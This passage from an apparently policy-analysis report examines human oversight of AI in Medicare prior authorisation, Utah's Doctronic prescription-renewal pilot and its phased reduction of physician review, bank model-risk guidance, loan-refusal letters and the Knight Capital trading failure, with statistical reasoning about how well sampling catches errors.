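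UnitedHealth says the lawsuit has no merit. It says nH Predict helps staff and families plan for the care a patient may need but does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare statute displaced them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue, partly because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

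Both lawsuits therefore depend heavily on what the insurers promised their customers. A patient whose insurer disclosed in the plan that software would make the first decision might have a weaker claim, though the rules on medical review would still apply.

### Medicare's own pilot

In 2026, traditional Medicare began its own trial of AI in prior authorisation, a six-state pilot called WISeR. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the total approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest.

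Out of 1,000 requests, the software approved 620 and left 380 for people to decide. Clinicians approved 220 of the 380, or 58%, which suggests that their review was more than nominal. Declining to approve a request may only have meant sending it to a person, so 58% is not necessarily the software's error rate on those requests. The figures also don't show whether the clinicians were right to refuse the other 160, or whether the software should have approved all 620.

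In the pilot's first three months, Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six companies running it, for problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals. Part of the companies' pay comes from the money that refusals save. Despite that incentive, their reviewers in Texas often overruled the software, but reviewers in other states may not do so as often.

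No comparable public figures show how often reviewers at Cigna and UnitedHealth disagreed with the software. A regulator could require insurers to publish these figures, along with the average review time per refusal and the results of a random recheck. Without the recheck, an insurer could inflate its disagreement rate by making the software refuse more requests and having reviewers approve them.

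### After the software goes live

After a hospital starts using an AI system, doctors may keep checking individual outputs while nobody checks the system as a whole. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Clinicians had helped with development and testing in nearly all the projects, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after deployment. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering a system's life from design to maintenance.

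Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" at launch is too strong. A hospital can monitor its software without describing this in a published study, and a paper written soon after launch may contain little about later monitoring. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 deployments were chosen at random, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with as many as 22% of all deployments having one. The result is still poor, because doctors who check single outputs are unlikely to notice drift.

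Hospitals will soon have less information for this monitoring. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software with a predictive tool, such as a score for the risk of readmission, has had to give users 31 facts about that tool. These include who developed and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer will monitor it. Developers have also had to manage the tool's risks. A federal rule, HTI-5, ends both duties on 28 December 2026. The agency behind the rule, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), presents it in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation.

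ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. HTI-5 also removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, and the government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not doctors treating patients.

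The commenters have the stronger argument. Records can protect people who don't read them, as aircraft maintenance logs protect passengers. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because much decision-support software avoids FDA regulation by letting clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA recommends that such software come with information about its data and validation, which overlaps with the model cards. But the recommendation is not binding, and software that doesn't count as a medical device needs no FDA review before sale, so a hospital may be the first to notice that the information is missing.

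SB 503 will partly replace the federal duties in California four days after they end. It requires developers to document training data, evaluation and limitations, but it applies only to software with a known or foreseeable risk of bias. The developer of a readmission score that was equally inaccurate for every group of patients might therefore owe the hospital no documents. Utah's draft law would instead require hospitals to obtain such information before they use a tool.

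Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic with one doctor and no AI committee has less bargaining power and may have nobody with time to read the answers.

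## How Utah's prescription pilots reduce physician review in stages

California requires a licensed person to decide on every prescription. Utah is testing whether software can renew some prescriptions before a doctor reads them and, eventually, without a doctor reading most of them. The state's AI office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The office's first clinical agreement of this kind was with Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39.

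Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* was signed in October 2025 and ran for 12 months. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not treat these renewals as unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic follows the terms.

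### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The original list has 192 drugs, ranging from vitamin E and allergy tablets to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already written it. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the memo also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug on the list.

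A patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets goes through these steps:

1. He creates a free account and proves his identity through an outside verification company.
2. He photographs the bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches his.
3. Doctronic looks him up in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
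4. The AI asks what he takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any tests he was due to have.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

A patient renewing a prescription through Doctronic's AI can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

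Much of this depends on what the patient knows. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a patient's tablets in May, but not that a blood test in June found his kidneys failing. The office considered allowing renewals only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's full health record or the patient accepted a free video visit. In May 2026 it instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and record why they decline. The office argued that the stricter rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults. But they could have taken the free visit, so the rule would have excluded only those who refused both options.

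Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, that physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Once Doctronic moves past full physician review, the doctor named on a prescription may never have seen the case. The agreement protects that doctor from state discipline for being the named prescriber, though injured patients can still sue.

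### The three phases

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases every quarter |

The doctor can stop a prescription before it reaches the patient only in phase one. In phase two, the doctor can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have taken the tablets. Neither phase two nor phase three would count as meaningful review under the draft law that Utah published in November 2026.

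The state now moves each medication group to phase two separately, after 250 renewals in that group and only if the office approves. The signed agreement had counted 250 patients in total, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* had already described a per-group threshold in January.

The new threshold is much safer. Under the old one, full review of blood thinners could have ended after 250 renewals of cholesterol and blood-pressure tablets, before a doctor had checked a single blood-thinner renewal. The drug list has nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before full review ends for the last group. The same problem can still arise within a group, because the cardiovascular class contains dozens of drugs and a few common ones could make up most of its 250 renewals.

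The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for any of them. The office can therefore decide whether the results are good enough after seeing them. This leaves room for judgment about an untried system, but makes it harder for outsiders to say that Doctronic has failed.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The following figures convert the published percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

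| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| First reviewer wanted more information, second reviewer agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Neither reviewer agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| Reviewer agreed with escalating | 193 |
| Reviewer thought the AI was overcautious | 87 |

First reviewers agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. Reviewers judged 31% of the escalations overcautious.

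The AI seems to separate easy cases from difficult ones. Doctors were content to renew 91% of the prescriptions it recommended, but thought it could have handled only 31% of those it escalated. If it had recommended every renewal, they would have agreed about 74% of the time.

The 97% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had wanted more information. The second opinion could therefore only raise the rate. If two doctors each independently objected to 9% of renewals, at least one would agree with the AI in 99% of cases, but both would agree in only 83%. For a regulator who wants to know how often a careful doctor would object, the 91% figure is the better starting point.

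The missing sample size also matters. If the 97% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to 99%. With 1,000 recommendations, the range would narrow to about 96% to 98%.

Agreement is also a weak measure of safety, because the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a warning sign of internal bleeding, the doctor could approve a blood thinner for the same reason the AI did. The reviewers also worked for the company whose AI they were judging, and they knew what the AI had recommended. The 9% is not an error rate, though, because a doctor who asks for another laboratory result has not necessarily found an error.

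The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a sensible benchmark because doctors often differ over borderline renewals. But measuring agreement between doctors would require second opinions on a random sample of cases, including ones the first doctor had approved, and the published percentages do not show whether Doctronic collected any.

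The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the pilot's safety record after about three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a doctor had approved every renewal, the record provides little evidence of how the AI would do without review.

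### What 250 clean cases can prove

If doctors review 250 renewals in one medication group and find no serious errors, they can rule out a rate of serious errors above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. At a rate of 1.2%, the chance of finding no serious errors in 250 renewals would be 0.988²⁵⁰, or about 5%. The same rate would produce about 120 serious errors in the next 10,000 renewals.

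This calculation assumes that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, like the reviewer in the earlier worked example, they could still find no serious errors in 250 cases when the true rate is about 2%.

If the 1,000 cases originally planned for phase two were also clean, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. But doctors would check those cases only after the AI had issued the renewals, so patients would be exposed to any errors while the state gathered this evidence.

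Sampling in phase three is poor at finding rare errors. If 10,000 renewals contain 10 serious errors, a random 10% sample misses all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 5% sample, the agreement's minimum, the chance is 60%. If doctors notice only 60% of the errors in the renewals they review, they would find none of the ten about 54% of the time, even with a 10% sample.

A sample is much better at revealing a general decline. If a software update raised the rate of serious errors to 2%, a 10% sample of 10,000 renewals would contain about 20 serious errors. Doctronic can also learn of mistakes in other ways, including patient complaints and pharmacist queries. A language model reviews every conversation too, although two models can miss the same mistakes.

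Doctronic's doctors could find more of the dangerous errors without reading more cases if they reviewed riskier drugs at a higher rate, instead of sampling all drugs at the same rate. If 500 of the 10,000 renewals were for blood thinners, they could read all 500 and a random 500 of the rest, and still review only 10% overall.

### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in a letter of 20 April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, since the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. A patient who keeps renewing without being reassessed could stay on an outdated treatment for years.

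Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, gave a more specific example in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), speaking for himself. Blood thinners on Doctronic's list become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Officials also noted that the board's role is advisory and invited it to examine the data and help vet future proposals.

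The reply was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, because patients were at least getting a doctor's check in phase one. It was a weaker answer to the board's main objection, which was to letting software make the decision, because phases two and three would allow that.

The office acted on some of the clinical concerns. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list. Its May memo also proposed that the AI ask everyone renewing certain blood thinners about bleeding, recent declines in neurological function, interacting painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90 and twice a year after that. These conditions would deal with much of Smith's example if patients recognise and report the symptoms.

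The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board in May. It warned that busy doctors would be pressured to approve whatever the AI recommended, which would make their supervision a formality. It also objected that there was little independent evidence of safety and that injured patients might struggle to find out who was responsible. It wanted regulators to require records of when clinicians step in, override the AI or reject its output.

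Public Citizen was right about the evidence. Doctronic's application relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

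Its warning about rubber stamps is harder to assess. Doctronic's doctors did not approve everything, since they asked for more information in 9% of the cases the AI recommended renewing. But if rubber-stamping is the main danger, that also weakens the case for keeping full review, because a doctor who approves every renewal in a few seconds adds little protection, as the Cigna case showed. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

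### How much access depends on ending review

The office's memo cites estimates that link about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for a first appointment with a new doctor, while the AI can renew a prescription in minutes. A patient who stops taking blood-pressure tablets during that wait may be in more danger than one who renews them through software that occasionally makes a mistake.

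Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. That would be around 37,500 deaths a year. But his examples of friction include medicine that patients cannot afford, which faster renewals do not fix. An association also does not prove that better access would prevent the deaths.

Utah already allows some renewals without a prescriber. If a patient has run out of a drug that is not a controlled substance, a pharmacist can use the pharmacy's records to dispense an emergency refill, either a 30-day supply or the amount last dispensed. The office cites this rule to argue that Doctronic should not face a higher standard than existing services. It also admits in its memo that the comparison is weak because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know them.

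The access argument is stronger for online renewal than for ending physician review. In phase one, a patient in a remote county can already request a renewal from home at any hour, although he may have to wait for a doctor to approve it. If the doctor takes two minutes per case and costs $150 an hour, her review adds $5 to each renewal. Ending it would save the $5 and the wait. Those savings would add up over millions of renewals, but the expense and delay of review are not what keep most patients from getting their medication.

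Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes Doctronic's founders, who argue that the cost of an AI consultation will fall from a few dollars to pennies, turning a shortage of doctors into "an engineering problem". If it does, the doctor's two minutes of review will make up most of the price. Whether to keep paying for that review should then depend on how many serious errors the doctor catches, which Utah could measure by planting known errors in phase one.

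### After October 2026

The pilot's 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. Doctronic could ask for an extension of up to a year, but according to the office's FAQ, the office must decide whether the pilot continues. The FAQ does not report a decision, so it is unclear whether the pilot is still running.

The FAQ does not name any medication group that has left phase one. Every renewal still needed a doctor's approval when Fierce Healthcare described the pilot seven months in, and The Inquirer reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state has started an independent evaluation, but neither the FAQ nor the slides for the medical board include any findings, so nearly all the evidence so far that the AI is safe comes from the company selling it.

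### Pilots that diagnose and treat

Utah extended the approach to new treatments in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists three new pilots, for first acne prescriptions, more prescription refills, and pelvic floor therapy care plans. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots.

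Nolla Health runs the acne pilot. Its AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe a few creams and gels, but no pills. It must block or escalate anyone under 18, anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The acne pilot's rules are stricter than Doctronic's in several ways. Expect Fitness, which runs the therapy pilot, may assess symptoms and assign exercises.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
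|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Diagnose acne and start treatment |
| Review at first | One doctor approves each renewal | Two independent doctors approve each prescription |
| Condition for less review | 250 renewals in a medication group | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases |
| Next stage | Doctors review every renewal afterwards | Doctors review cases weekly, afterwards |
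| Final stage | Monthly sample of 5–10% | Monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, in which the AI must not prescribe. After a serious harm or system failure, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to full physician review.

Publishing a pass mark is a clear improvement, but Utah also needs to say how it counts agreement. Under that pass mark, Doctronic's first results would fail if only the first reviewer's opinion counted (91%) and pass if agreement with either reviewer were enough (97%).

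The condition on hard stops is less demanding than it sounds, because only patients who should trigger one can test it. If 300 people use the service and 5% of them should trigger a hard stop, the AI is tested 15 times. Even if it catches all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Nolla could settle the question with less effort by running thousands of made-up cases through the system before launch.

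The office says that "the evidence we require rises with the risk". It is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do great harm or be hard to undo. This reasoning matches the expected-harm formula and explains why every prescribing pilot so far has excluded controlled substances and emergency care.

Utah has not consistently matched its requirements to the risk of each drug. Doctronic needs 250 renewals in each medication group, whether the group contains vitamins or blood thinners. It would need about 3,000 renewals without a serious error to show that such errors occur in fewer than one in a thousand blood thinner renewals. The acne pilot begins with two doctors per prescription because it starts new treatment, while a blood thinner renewal requires only one, even though a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed and the wrong acne cream usually just irritates the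 skin.

### Licensing the software

Some states may go further than temporary agreements. The Inquirer reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours wider use of AI. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. Texas and Wyoming, like Utah, waive some rules for AI companies.

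A licence would shift some power from the state to the company. Utah can end its agreements at any time and for any reason, and each covers one product for at most a few years. A licence is usually a lasting permission that the state needs grounds to revoke. That would make it easier for companies to invest but harder for regulators to back out if the early evidence proved misleading.

Adam Meier, Cicero's director of health policy, told The Inquirer that opposition to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' fears about their incomes and jobs. Doctors do have a financial interest in remaining the only people who can prescribe. But whether Smith is right about ulcers and blood thinners doesn't depend on his income, and Utah changed the drug list in response to similar concerns.

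Licensing also has supporters among the pilot's critics. Bressman wants AI to meet common standards before it practises, as doctors must, and compares the present to the early twentieth century, when medical training was uneven. The state's slides describe one version, in which the FDA would evaluate the software's training and the state would then supervise the software through a "digital residency". But the FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell The Inquirer whether they had sought its permission.

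Software also changes in ways that a newly qualified doctor does not. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's advisory group, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after it has passed its first review. A licence for an AI prescriber would therefore need to cover only a particular version, and after a major update the tool would have to return to full physician review until doctors had checked enough new cases.

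## Credit, trading and financial advice

Utah is still working out how to recheck medical software that changes after approval. Banks have faced a similar problem for decades, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and those models go out of date. US regulators rewrote their guidance on checking such models in April 2026 but left out the newest kinds of AI.

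### Materiality and effective challenge

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as credit scores, and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

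How closely a bank should examine a model depends largely on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose matters because a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally counts as riskier than other models.

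Suppose a bank uses one model to approve $5 billion of mortgages and another to predict how many customers will visit each branch. The mortgage model is material on both counts and needs rigorous oversight. The bank may only need to keep the branch model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it matter more. This is true even if the branch model is more complicated, because although complexity adds to what the guidance calls inherent risk, a complicated model that affects little can still be immaterial.

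Exposure and purpose both describe how important a model is to the bank. If a model wrongly refuses someone a $25,000 loan, the bank misses out on some interest, but the applicant may go out of business. A small lending programme could therefore be immaterial to a large bank even though its refusals do serious harm. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by classifying credit scoring of individuals as high-risk regardless of the portfolio's size.

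The guidance also calls for effective challenge, in which experts analyse a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need the knowledge to find its faults, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to make the bank act. For example, an analyst might find that the mortgage model was trained only on data from years of rising house prices. Her review is not effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore it.

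These requirements resemble Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer. Expertise provides epistemic access, standing provides causal power, and independence helps with intentions, because someone whose bonus depends on launching a model has a reason not to find fault with it. But effective challenge examines the model as a whole, so while it might reveal that the model underestimates the incomes of thousands of self-employed people, it will not correct any one applicant's file.

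SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. This lets banks focus on the models that matter most. It also means that an examiner who finds no effective challenge to a bank's models may have little basis for criticism until she finds such a violation or practice.

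### Generative AI outside the guidance

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank must set controls for them through its own risk management, including whether to validate a language model as it would a credit score, how often to retest it, and who is responsible for each agent. American Banker complained that the guidance leaves many such concerns for bankers to resolve.

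In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that "in the near future" the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI. In June the Financial Express described the request as still planned, and noted that the agencies would use it only to gather views before deciding whether to act. It is unclear whether they have published it since.

The exclusion does not stop banks from using the technology for important decisions. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the OCC said in the spring that banks may consider expanding generative and agentic AI to "material financial decisions". A bank could therefore have detailed guidance on an ordinary scoring formula but much less on an agent that approves loans.

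The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the government's new name for AI, from an executive order. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no expectations for banks.

The OCC's framework (2026) bases risk mainly on the possible consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank hands over and how much human oversight remains, and less on technical sophistication. The OCC's example is a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists customer impact and reversibility among the factors a bank could consider, which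 partly corrects SR 26-2's focus on the bank. The OCC adds in a footnote that it prepared the framework with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that routine examinations now cover AI governance, outside suppliers and kill switches, which are controls for shutting a system down. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that regulators were asking whether banks can control increasingly autonomous systems. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own questions and risk tiers, according to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. None of this establishes when a person must approve an output, but a bank that cannot explain how it would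 stop an agent should expect a difficult examination.

### One loan application

A self-employed plumber asks his bank for $25,000 to replace his van. He earns $6,000 a month and pays $1,500 a month on existing debts, and the new loan would add $500. The bank lends only if debt payments would take up at most 43% of income. His payments would take up 33%, so he should qualify.

But some of his customers pay through a phone app, and the software that reads his bank statements does not recognise those deposits as income. It records his income as $4,000 a month, which raises the ratio to 50%. The example is invented, but banks can now automate each step.

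| Stage | What happens | Chance of correcting the error |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Software records an income of $4,000 | Good, if someone compares the figure with the statements |
| Score | The bank's model gives him a low score | Fair, if the screen shows that income lowered it |
| Summary | A language model writes that his income does not support the loan | Poor, unless the summary links to the statements |
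| Review | A loan officer reads the score and the summary | Good if she opens the statements, close to zero if she doesn't |
| Decision | The bank refuses the loan and sends its reasons | Depends on whether the plumber objects |

The score and the summary both come from the same wrong number, but because they agree, the officer could easily take them for two separate signs that the plumber can't afford the loan. She can find the missing $2,000 a month if she has the statements and ten minutes to check them, but even a conscientious officer can't find it from the summary alone.

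The SR 26-2 guidance applies to a conventional scoring model but not to the language model that wrote the summary. A busy officer may be influenced more by a clear paragraph than by a number, so a bank that tested only the score would leave untested the summary she actually reads.

The cheapest remedy is to show the plumber the $4,000 figure before anyone calculates a score. He would notice the mistake immediately, and his time costs the bank nothing. This would not help with every error, since he can't judge whether the model gives too much weight to self-employment. A dishonest applicant might also "correct" a figure that was right, so the bank could ask for evidence whenever someone disputes the software's figure, and send only those cases to the officer.

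Giving the officer more discretion would be less certain to help. In the European lending and hiring experiment, professionals ignored much of the AI's useful advice and still absorbed some of its bias. And if an officer in the EU almost always followed the score, the score itself could count as the decision under the SCHUFA ruling.

### The reasons for a refusal

A loan applicant's last protection is the letter telling him the lender's decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender generally has 30 days from receiving a consumer's completed application to tell him its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. The lender can't just say that he failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The reasons must describe factors it actually considered,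 and the official commentary suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

The plumber's letter might give the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The bank did refuse him for that reason, but it had his income wrong. He knows what he earns, so he has grounds to phone the bank. In the expected-harm formula, a specific reason raises d, the chance that the recipient notices an error. However, he notices it only after the refusal, and correcting the file will not get him the van if the seller has already found another buyer.

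The duty requires a lender to name the factor but not to explain how it counted against the applicant, so the letter need not mention the $4,000. The plumber may conclude that the bank wants customers who earn more than he does, and give up. This weakness matters more when software supplies the data. Printing the figure the bank used would make the letter a much better check and would cost almost nothing.

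Regulation B also requires the lender to know how a refusal was decided. The reasons given must come from the factors the model scored if the score decided it, or from the parts of the applicant's record that the officer reviewed if a person did. If the bank uses both, the reasons must come from whichever part the applicant failed. For example, if the plumber's score was acceptable but the officer refused the application because the AI's summary called the plumber's income "irregular", the letter must give irregular income as the reason, and the bank needs a record of it.

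A language model that drafts the letter from the finished file might give a plausible reason, such as a short credit history, that played no part in the decision. An employee who checks only that the letter is clear and polite would approve it. To catch the error, she needs to compare the stated reason with the scoring record or the officer's notes. The regulation makes no exception for models that are difficult to explain, so a lender that cannot identify the real reasons for a model's decisions should not use the model to refuse people credit.

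### Knight Capital and the speed of trading

Trading leaves less time for human review than lending does. A trading program may send thousands of orders in a second, and prices can move before a person has read the first one. Firms therefore have to put most of their safeguards in place before trading begins. Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, collapsed after failing to do so.

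According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight installed new trading software on seven of eight servers in late July 2012, but a technician missed the last one. When trading opened on 1 August, a setting meant for the new software switched on a function on that server that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The function kept sending orders because it could no longer detect that they had already been filled.

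In about 45 minutes, the fault turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which means it sold them without owning them. It lost more than $460 million, and investors had to rescue it within days.

No reviewer could have approved those trades one at a time. They went through at an average of about 1,500 a second, and a person spending five seconds on each would have needed more than 5,500 hours to check them all.

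Knight had people on the loop, but they lacked the information to act well. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not set these up as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The staff who monitored the firm's positions relied on a screen that raised no automatic alarm. Once engineers knew something was wrong, they misunderstood the fault and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. That activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

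The SEC's Market Access Rule, in force since 2011, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to use automatic pre-trade controls. These must block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size looks like a mistake. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, a working limit would have kept them to about $140,000. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

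With such limits in place, people decide beforehand how much the program may risk, software enforces their decision, and people decide after a stop whether it is safe to start again. Baum and Laux thought this kind of advance limit might remain workable for fast agents. It works without anyone having to recognise a bad trade, but it applies equally to good and bad trades, so a program can lose money all day as long as it stays within its limits.

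A limit at one firm also doesn't restrict trading at other firms. If 200 firms each let an AI agent sell up to $10 million of the same bond, the agents could all respond to the same news and sell $2 billion of it without any of them breaching a limit. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that agents reacting alike could amplify swings in a market under stress. She suggested exploring market-wide controls that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

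Shutting a system down can also do harm. A trading program that stops halfway through a hedge, with the shares bought but the offsetting contract not yet sold, leaves its owner exposed to a fall in price. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that a kill switch might stop a faulty system but also block payments across the financial system. A bank should therefore test its shut-off in advance.

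### Doubts about the human in the loop

Breeden's speech drew attention mainly for her remark that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic". Seers (2026) read this as a possible change of position, since the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Only that April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

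She doubted that people can approve all agent actions, and in trading they plainly cannot, but she did not say that banks should stop reviewing loan refusals. Her other main example was shopping. Consumers have so far used AI agents mostly for recommendations and made the purchases themselves, but companies are working to automate the purchase too, so that someone could tell an agent to refill the fridge.

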